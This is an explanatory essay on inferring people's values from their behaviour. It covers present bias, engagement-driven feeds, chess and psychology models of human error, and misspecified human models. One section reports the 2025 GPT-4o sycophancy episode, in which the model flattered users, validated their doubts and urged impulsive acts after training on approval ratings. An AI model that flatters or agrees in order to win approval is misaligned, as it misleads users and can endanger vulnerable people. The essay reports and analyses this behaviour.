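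### People who see it coming and people who don't

If asked in February, nearly everyone would choose seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April. But when 1 April comes, most people put the job off until 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give this example in *Doing It Now or Later*. They distinguish *sophisticated* people, who foresee that they will change their minds, from *naive* people, who expect to stick to their plans.

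Suppose a job takes 10 units of effort today and one more unit for each day of delay. A naive person with a present-bias factor of 0.9 weighs tomorrow's 11 units as 9.9, so she decides to do the job tomorrow. The next day she compares 11 with 10.8 and puts it off again. Even this small bias keeps her from ever doing the job, although every day she intends to do it the next day. An observer who watched her for a year would conclude that she doesn't want the job done.

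Foresight helps with unpleasant jobs, but it can do harm when the reward is immediate. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner 10 units of pleasure this year, 16 next year or 26 the year after, and her present-bias factor is 0.5. If she is naive, she compares 10 now with half of 26 and plans to wait two years. She then opens the bottle next year, because 16 now beats half of 26. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would open it next year, so waiting is worth only half of 16 to her, and she drinks it today. Her tastes and bias are the same in both cases, but she gets 10 units of pleasure if she is sophisticated and 16 if she is naive. So an observer can't assume that self-aware people's choices are closer to their values.

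Sophisticated people sometimes pay to restrict their own options, for example by checking into a clinic to stop drinking. Naive people see no need to, so this behaviour is evidence of sophistication, but it is easy to misread. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in their 2015 article that someone who keeps buying small, expensive packets of snacks may be guarding against her own greed, or may wrongly predict each time that she won't want much. They think most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive, and report that data precise enough to measure the mixture is hard to find.

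### Inferring what a tempted person wants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model observer that allows for both temptation and false beliefs. Their scenarios use a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a Donut Store she passes on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that store and eats at the cafe.

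A perfect planner would not take Alice's walk. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one value on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −7 a step later, the cafe is worth 3 and then 5, and *k* is 1 per step. The cafe is better in total, by 8 to 3. The closer branch is five steps from the start, the store on Alice's route six and the cafe nine. When she sets out, a donut from the closer branch is worth 0.67 to her, one from the store on her route 0.55 and the cafe 0.75, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the store on her route, a donut is worth 6.5 and the cafe, three steps further on, only 1.75. Beth foresees this change. A route to the cafe that avoids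 that store is one step longer and is worth 0.69 to her, slightly more than a donut from the closer branch.

The observer considers many combinations of how much the person values each restaurant, which places she believes are open, how steeply she discounts, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. It starts with equal probabilities for the possible values of each factor, calculates how likely the observed walk is under each combination, and applies Bayes' rule. Evans and colleagues write the person's decision process as a short program and use general-purpose software to reason backward from the walk, which makes it easy to add other biases.

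The observer concludes from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not by enough to walk past the donut store. Beth's detour is more ambiguous when the Noodle Shop is closed, because she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

In another scenario, the same person buys a donut on two occasions and takes Beth's detour to the cafe on a third. The observer assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe. When its human model left out time inconsistency, it inferred that she prefers donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

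Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's judgements. In their first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing evidence from earlier days that she liked the cafe. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people saw one walk without that background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, and the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the model as for people. In the third, 50 people saw the two donuts and the detour, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe.

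The first two experiments are better evidence than the third. In the third, the 54% share has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. Its closeness to 59% means little, because the 54% is a proportion of people and the 59% is a degree of confidence. People also already think of donuts as a temptation, so the names may have influenced them. Like the food-truck studies, the experiments measure agreement with human judges rather than accuracy. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

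Watching such a person for longer may not settle what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters, and of others who don't discount exponentially, generally reveals too little about the reward function to identify the best policy.

### Wanting without liking

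Alice enjoys her donut, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for three decades that the brain systems that make us pursue things are separate from those that make us enjoy them. In the 1980s, most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues thought so too, until their own studies of food reward in rats changed their minds. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, while rats with blocked dopamine do the opposite. Yet changing dopamine does not reliably change the reactions that show how much an animal enjoys the taste.

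Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean an urge set off by a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette packet. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this from everyday wanting, in which a person has a goal in mind. The urge and the enjoyment normally go together, but *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes an enormous craving in addiction that persists long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even though the addict knows it does harm. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues against the older view that dopamine is pleasure. If it were, and repeated use made the dopamine system more sensitive, addicts would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less, but nobody thinks addiction works that way.

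If a rat with raised dopamine presses a lever twice as often for sugar, an observer who measures value by effort will conclude that the rat now values sugar more. Adding hyperbolic discounting to the model of human behaviour doesn't correct this kind of mistake. An observer using that model would infer that an addict gets a large immediate pleasure that outweighs later harm, when the addict may feel hardly any pleasure.

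The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls is sceptical of the split between wanting and liking, which he calls an "apparent dissociation" in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. In his theory, genes or learning specify what counts as a reward, and this single specification explains both why an animal works for the reward and what it feels on getting it. He still accepts that learned cues can drive an animal to approach rewards and that this contributes to addiction, which is enough reason for an observer to be careful about treating urges as values.

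### More engagement, less benefit

A guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping that he will take it away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare social media companies to this host. In their model, a company that cares only about its users' welfare can still harm them by assuming that their behaviour reveals their preferences.

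The model divides a user into an impulsive *system 1* and a forward-looking *system 2*. System 2 gets a value *v* from each post while it is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else, for every post it sees. After each post it stays interested with probability *q*. But if a post appeals to system 1, which happens with probability *p*, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average, system 2 has its fill after 1/(1 − *q*) posts, and system 1 then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*). For a user who visits at all,

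session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *p* × *W*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 stays away altogether. With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, making the posts more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
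| above 5/6 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The company sees the session lengths in the middle column grow steadily, and then the user deletes her account. If the company had instead kept the posts interesting for longer, with *p* at 0 and *q* at about 0.93, she would also have read 14 posts, and her benefit would have been 7. A company that records only session lengths can't distinguish these two feeds.

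Moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose the change that raises *p* also raises the value of each post by 0.4 × *p*. The user's benefit is then highest at *p* = 0.5, where it reaches 6. But a company that maximises session length will keep raising *p* to about 0.9, where sessions last 18 or 19 posts and the benefit is zero again. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the host should find out which foods are like chips and which are like salad, and rely less on how much people eat of the chip-like ones, rather than ban chips.

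The model is theoretical, and its user is more sophisticated than most people. Her system 2 alone decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how much it will gain. Under these assumptions, returning to the app would be good evidence that it benefits her. But someone who picks up her phone on impulse, or expects to stop after five minutes and doesn't, could return every day to something that does her no good.

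### What users did and what they said

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter users' behaviour with their stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets mainly by predicted engagement, such as whether the user would reply or linger. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

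Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But people rated its choices only slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings), which suggests that time spent is a poor measure of what they wanted. They rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17).

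Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore has drawbacks too. It is unclear how far the results apply to the full site, because the re-ranking used so few tweets and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

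Designers can improve a feed without following either signal alone. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

People's statements about their preferences can be quite informative when the question is specific, although economists have often trusted choices more, because people may say what they think an interviewer wants to hear and then do something else. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate particular films. A member's single guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's machine signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter.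 The most confident members were somewhat too optimistic. Most requests for a guess went unanswered, which is a practical reason why companies rely on behaviour, since users supply it without effort.

### The flattering chatbot

Users' explicit approval can mislead a company as badly as the time they spend. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

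OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The usual reward formula can't correct for this consistent bias because it treats mistaken ratings as random errors.

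The tests before release relied on similar evidence. OpenAI ran *A/B tests*, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

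Later reporting makes the episode look less like an oversight. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged flattery. But the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, according to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The company overruled the team when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the decisive measures of success. Return rates cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but they still don't show whether a user is satisfied or dependent.

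OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and finally removed it on 13 February 2026. By then a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. In October 2026, eight US states sued the company, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these allegations.

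### Which self counts

When a person plans one thing and does another, a machine meant to serve her has to decide whether to follow the plan or the action. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the plan, treating system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin also favour the plan, and recommend judging a person's life by what she would want if she were fully informed and considering it from a distance. This amounts to removing the present-bias factor from her preferences.

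The best argument for this is that each day's self gives extra weight only to its own day. At any other time, she has no reason to give that day extra weight, and on most days she would refuse to. In the example with *k* = 0.2, she prefers the 110 for the first 25 days and changes her mind only in the last five. O'Donoghue and Rabin also considered a more cautious standard, under which one outcome is better only if the person prefers it at every point in time. They found that the two standards often agree. They agree about the sophisticated wine owner, for example, because her present self and both later selves would judge waiting the full two years better than drinking the wine today.

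The naive owner is harder to judge. In the first year she preferred to wait, but in the second she prefers to open the bottle, and does. The cautious standard does not settle whether this was a mistake, and anyone who says it was is judging her by the planner's preferences. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge in their 2015 article that economists have no agreed criterion for judging such choices, and some welfare economists doubt that a consistent inner planner exists.

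There are good reasons to take a person's choice in the moment seriously, even when it departs from her plan. She feels the hunger or tiredness when she chooses, and she may have misjudged it when she planned. Someone who has just had a big lunch, for example, may plan a very small dinner. O'Donoghue and Rabin list mispredicting one's future tastes as a separate source of bad decisions. People also tell others their plans, so plans can reflect what sounds respectable. And an observer may mistake an unusual taste for temptation. O'Donoghue and Rabin think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in taste, prices and the company people kept when young than from differences in present bias. An observer who assumed that every heavy smoker really wanted not to smoke would often be overriding a real liking.

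The end of GPT-4o illustrates this worry about paternalism. One user told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, and called its removal evil. People campaigned for months to keep it, so their preference is hard to describe as an impulse. A researcher at Syracuse University found a clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the campaign's posts. The Decoder also reports that a support group has collected roughly 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots, most of them involving this model. Siding with the planner wouldn't have settled what OpenAI should do, since many of the people it was protecting wanted the model on reflection too. OpenAI's official reason was declining use, but officials had also said internally that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. That is a judgement about what is good for users, regardless of which self's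 preferences one follows.

A milder approach is to help people keep the plans they have made, by letting them turn off autoplay, set a time limit or ask for a feed without certain topics. This doesn't override anyone's choices, and it suits Beth, who knows she needs it. Alice expects to walk past the donuts and sees no reason to ask for help, so a machine built to help her would have to decide whether to raise the subject.

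## Learning the pattern of human errors from data

An observer can see that Alice gave in to temptation only if somebody has already built temptation into its human model. Researchers supplied each of the errors so far by hand, as a discount rate, a search depth or a chance of forgetting. But people also go wrong in ways that nobody has thought to write down. The alternative is to learn the human model from data, which takes three steps:

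1. Collect behaviour in tasks where the observer knows what people are aiming for, such as chess games.
2. Fit a model of how people's actions fall short of that aim.
3. Use the fitted model to infer people's aims in tasks where the observer doesn't know them.

Reddy and colleagues learned people's beliefs about a spacecraft's controls from data, and Ghosal and colleagues learned β. Each model could represent only one type of error, whereas a large neural network could in principle learn any systematic error.

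The third step works only if people make the same errors in the new tasks as in the old ones, which is called the *transfer assumption*. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If she does this with every paper, an observer who knows she wants to meet her deadlines will learn that she badly underestimates how long work takes. Suppose she then starts a funding application two weeks before it is due, although it needs four. The observer infers that she wants to submit it and has misjudged the time again. But if she has written a dozen such applications and knows exactly how long they take, her late start suggests that she doesn't much care about this one. The observer can't tell which is true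 from her record with papers.

### A planner learned from scratch

Shah and colleagues tried the approach on simulated people in small grid worlds, where seven squares were good or bad to stand on and a move could slip sideways. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would work, or discounted hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, which chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

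The observer used a neural network instead of a hand-written planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate a standard planning method, which calculates the value of each square from the values of the squares around it. Training changes the network's weights, so the network can learn to plan badly in the same way as a particular person. The observer can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies match the person's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

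Behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's rewards and how they plan, because someone who likes certain squares and plans well behaves exactly like someone who hates them but always chooses the plan they would like least. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two extra assumptions. In the first, the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 worlds, learned the planner there, and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. It trained a neural network to plan perfectly, then adjusted this planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

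To score each method, they had a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward it collected. These are the averages over the perfect planner and the five biased ones:

| How the observer modelled the person | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% |
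| Network that learned the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that started near optimal and adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumed perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Both learned planners did well in both columns, while each fixed assumption did badly in one of them. But for people without noise, the exact calculation beat every network, even though its assumption was wrong for five of the six people. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network to plan is much larger than the gain from learning the biases. The table supports this only for people without noise. The comparison also lacks an exact calculation that allows for noise, which might have beaten every other method.

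The exact calculation probably did so well because the task was forgiving. Shah and colleagues suggest that as long as a person eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes perfect planning can identify it and needs to know little else.

They also tested a version without the near-optimal starting point, in which the observer learned the planner and the rewards together with nothing to anchor them. Planning with the inferred rewards then earned only about 3% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards alone, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, against 62% to 64% for the two anchored versions. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless.

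The study used only simulated people. A real person would have to supply thousands of demonstrations with known aims, which is realistic only where people already produce such records.

### Chess models that predict mistakes

Online chess is one such place. The Maia programs learn from millions of recorded games to predict the move a player of a given rating will make, including bad moves. Ordinary chess programs look for the best move instead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, Maia-3, which was trained on games of a few minutes each from the site Lichess. It takes in the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings, and gives a probability for every legal move.

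Maia-3's top prediction matched the player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia, which had a separate network for each band of ratings. No program could get close to 100%, because even the same amateur won't always play the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out.

Maia-3 describes a typical player at each rating, but an observer usually wants to know about one person. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining an earlier Maia on a single player's games raised accuracy by four or five percentage points with at least 5,000 games, but didn't help with about 1,000. A newer method starts from players with a similar style and needs only about 20 games.

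Maia can improve on the Boltzmann observer's inference about the chess player who made three losing moves. Suppose Maia predicts that 40% of players with her rating fall into each of three different traps. With β at 2, as before, someone who wants to lose would step into each one 88% of the time. Each losing move then multiplies the odds that she wants to lose by 2.2 instead of 7.4. Starting from 1%, the probability that she wants to lose rises to about 10% after three such moves, instead of 80%. The 88% still comes from the Boltzmann formula, because there is no large collection of games by people trying to lose.

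Chess also allows a direct test of the transfer assumption. Monroe and colleagues excluded from Maia-3's training data every position after either player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, because hurried moves are noisier. Maia-3 has therefore learned the errors of people who have time to think. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, built a similar model that also takes the clock times as input, and compared the two on games from May 2026. The models were nearly equal on the kind of position Maia-3 was trained on, at 57.5% for Maia-3 and 57.9% for the new model. When players had less than 5% of their time left, Maia-3 was 4.9 points behind. Giving the new model clock readings from other games removed 4.3 of those points, so the clock explains most of the gap.

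Dziwniel and Lu then trained two smaller models on the same games, hiding the clock from one of them. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model that saw the clock on 11.4%, and the other model on 9.5%. When the researchers told the model that saw the clock that the players had plenty of time, its rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. A pattern of errors learned under one condition therefore carried over imperfectly to another, even within the same game. The difference is too small to make an observer think that hurried players want to lose, but it could be larger between settings that differ more, such as chess and choosing a pension.

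Some human errors learned from data do carry over to unfamiliar situations. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with a much stronger chess program so that Maia would face positions unlike those in its training games ("centaur" is the chess term for a partnership between human and machine). Maia still showed most of the human habits that the researchers checked for, though it was no more reluctant than its partner to move pieces backwards.

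Maia predicts moves without marking any of them as mistakes. We can call a predicted move an error because we know that players want to win and a stronger program can show that the move loses. A stronger program couldn't grade Nora's choices about her umbrella, because whether a choice is a mistake depends on how much she minds getting wet.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The team collected 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote each one out as text that included the instructions, what the participant saw, and which key they pressed. They then trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict the key presses.

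The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for specialist models psychologists built for particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These figures convert the average logarithmic scores back into probabilities.) Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

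The tests on unfamiliar experiments measure transfer more directly. One experiment had the same structure as another in the training data but a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of 60%, against 54% for the specialist model. In another, people chose among three slot machines, and no experiment in the training data had exactly three. Centaur gave their choices 66%, while the specialist model gave them 38%, barely better than guessing. Centaur also did better than plain Llama on logic problems, a subject the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data.

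A model can predict people's choices accurately without behaving as they do. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 50 times, notices that the other now pays better, and plays that one 50 times. A rule that predicts "same as last time" will be wrong only once in those hundred plays, but if the rule played on its own, it would never switch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) used this distinction to test Centaur. When Centaur played a game in which the better machine changes halfway through, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the old machine to the end, whereas people adapt after a few tries. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do and predicted their choices less well than a specialist model.

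Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play on its own, and reported that it earned about as many points as people in one slot-machine task and explored to a similar degree. On the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't explore more when it had more turns left. Both can be true, since Centaur could match people's score and overall exploration without adjusting how much it explored to the number of turns left.

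**Ignoring the task.** *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to regularities in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four experiments where Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A person would press J, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, and did so more accurately than the specialist models in all four experiments. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of earlier key presses, Centaur still beat the specialist models in two. Its predictions got worse with each change, so it does use the task description to some extent.

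Other critics object that Centaur doesn't share human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Centaur's predictions have held up better than the claim that it resembles a mind. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice by running fifty experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. Such theories can also fit real people in experiments the agents had not used. But Centaur is no longer the best model of its kind. On a planning task in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters gave people's choices a typical probability of 79%, compared with 63% for Centaur, which has 70 billion.

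For inferring values, the most important kind of transfer is within one person, from a task where her aim is known to one where it isn't. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trained a model to predict a person's choices in one experiment from her choices in a different one. The model beat Centaur on types of experiment that were new to it. After it read how someone played a slot-machine game, its internal state partly predicted how much risk she would take in a card game. Some information about a person therefore carries over between tasks, but predictions were still noticeably worse for new types of experiment than for familiar ones.

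### Values, errors or the mixture

One of the choices in Centaur's training data is between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, yet many people take the 3. They may value certainty, or they may have misjudged the odds. Centaur can predict how many people will take the 3 without identifying their reason, because both reasons lead to the same choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues on similar grounds that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't.

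An observer of values needs less than the explanation of the mind that those critics want. It needs a planner that predicts the behaviour that would follow from each possible aim, so that it can find the aim that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Centaur seems to offer this, because its input states the participant's aim in words ("get the most points", for instance). An observer could substitute different aims and see which best predicts what the person did. Liu and Ding's experiment suggests that this would work badly. If Centaur predicts nearly the same choices after the instructions change, an observer could learn almost nothing from its predictions about which instructions the person was following.

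A predictive model can still help researchers find errors that a hand-written planner has missed. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated a rule in which people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted much worse than Centaur did. Among the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, the researchers found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A rule that gave weight to both the number of positive ratings and the most reliable expert fitted as well as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, it is a short formula that anyone can inspect, and an observer can use it whatever the person is choosing between. Someone still has to decide whether following the majority is a mistake or a reasonable way to save effort.

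### What language models assume about people

Language models learn about people from text even if nobody trains them on experiments, and many AI systems now rely on that knowledge to work out what a user wants. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate that knowledge is by asking five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which gamble a person would take in each of nearly 10,000 pairs.

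When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and those choices was 0.61. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely. Without step-by-step reasoning, predictions were more erratic, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what humans had chosen. One possible reason the predictions for humans followed the rule too closely is that editing removes many human mistakes from books and articles.

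Liu and colleagues then reversed the task. The models saw 47 choices among bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings. When the bundles contained electric shocks instead, the correlation was 0.87. This fits Griffiths's remark that people overrate each other's rationality. A language model that makes the same inferences as its users can therefore seem to understand people very well while sharing their mistake about how rational people are. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices between the gambles, so they couldn't measure whether the models overrate human rationality by more than people do.

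The models in that study are now old. Work published in 2026 has mostly examined what newer models choose for themselves, which is weaker evidence about what they expect of others. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found a more mixed pattern, although the advanced models it tested were of the same generation as Liu and colleagues'. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked a model to predict a person's choice or to make the choice itself. If that still holds, reasoning models probably still expect people to be more rational than they are.

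Centaur's advantage over plain Llama suggests that training on human choices reduces this bias, but whether a developer should want to reduce it depends on what the model is for. Liu and colleagues propose separate models for meeting people's expectations and for simulating their behaviour. A model that assumes a user is rational will usually understand her requests, because she words them for listeners who assume the same, but if she takes a bad gamble, the model will conclude that she wanted it.

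## What happens when the assumed human model is wrong

Whether researchers write a human model by hand or learn it from data, it will be wrong somewhere. They call a mismatch between the model and how the person actually plans *misspecification*, and it can be as simple as a mistake about what was on a shelf.

A shopper buys brand B because the shop has run out of brand A. An observer mistakenly thinks both were on the shelf. The observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either brand, and assumes she values her favourite 1 unit more than the other. With β at 2, the Boltzmann formula implies that she would buy B 88% of the time if she preferred it and 12% of the time if she preferred A, so the observer becomes 88% sure that she prefers B. But she would have bought B whichever she preferred, so the purchase is no evidence about her tastes. If A is still missing on her next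 two visits and she buys B again, the observer will be 99.8% sure that she prefers B.

### Mistakes about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's *choice set*, the options she is really choosing among. In its example, a supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the more expensive one, which has fewer peanuts, because of its flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she compared both packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

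To find out what such errors cost, they simulated people in four small grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. Each simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The observer inferred her reward function using a wrong choice set, and a robot then acted on the result. The researchers compared the robot's score with that of a robot whose observer knew the right choice set, so the regret is negative where the error happened to help:

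| The observer's error | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | 0.00 |
| Added options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Did both | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping her set with the observer's turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero when the two mistakes are equally likely. Real mistakes probably aren't so evenly balanced, since people overlook options in predictable ways.

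The last row averages 24 cases. Most are harmless, but a few are terrible, with regret as high as 24.7. In one of these, the person can take only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The observer doesn't know about the other route and thinks she could have taken several shorter, safer ones. Because her route is the worst of those the observer considers, the observer concludes that she likes lava and long journeys, which is the opposite of the truth.

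Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure of a person's choice set should assume a larger one, because this makes the worst case less likely. The inference can still be wrong. The observer in the shop assumed a larger choice set than the shopper had, and is wrong whenever the shopper prefers A, as in the fourth row of the table.

### Good predictions, wrong values

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that observers can be wrong about what people know and what they are planning. For example, if someone keeps forgetting her password and resetting it, an observer whose model doesn't include forgetting may infer that she likes resetting passwords.

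Steinhardt and Evans's main example is a woman with nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort whichever day she does it, and finishing earlier is very slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never. She cares about the paper but puts it off until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans used two models to infer her values from her behaviour. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. The second allowed for the possibility that she discounted hyperbolically, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

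When she finally wrote the paper, the first observer's estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The observer now explained all nine days as very noisy behaviour, so it had learned almost nothing from watching her finish something she cared about.

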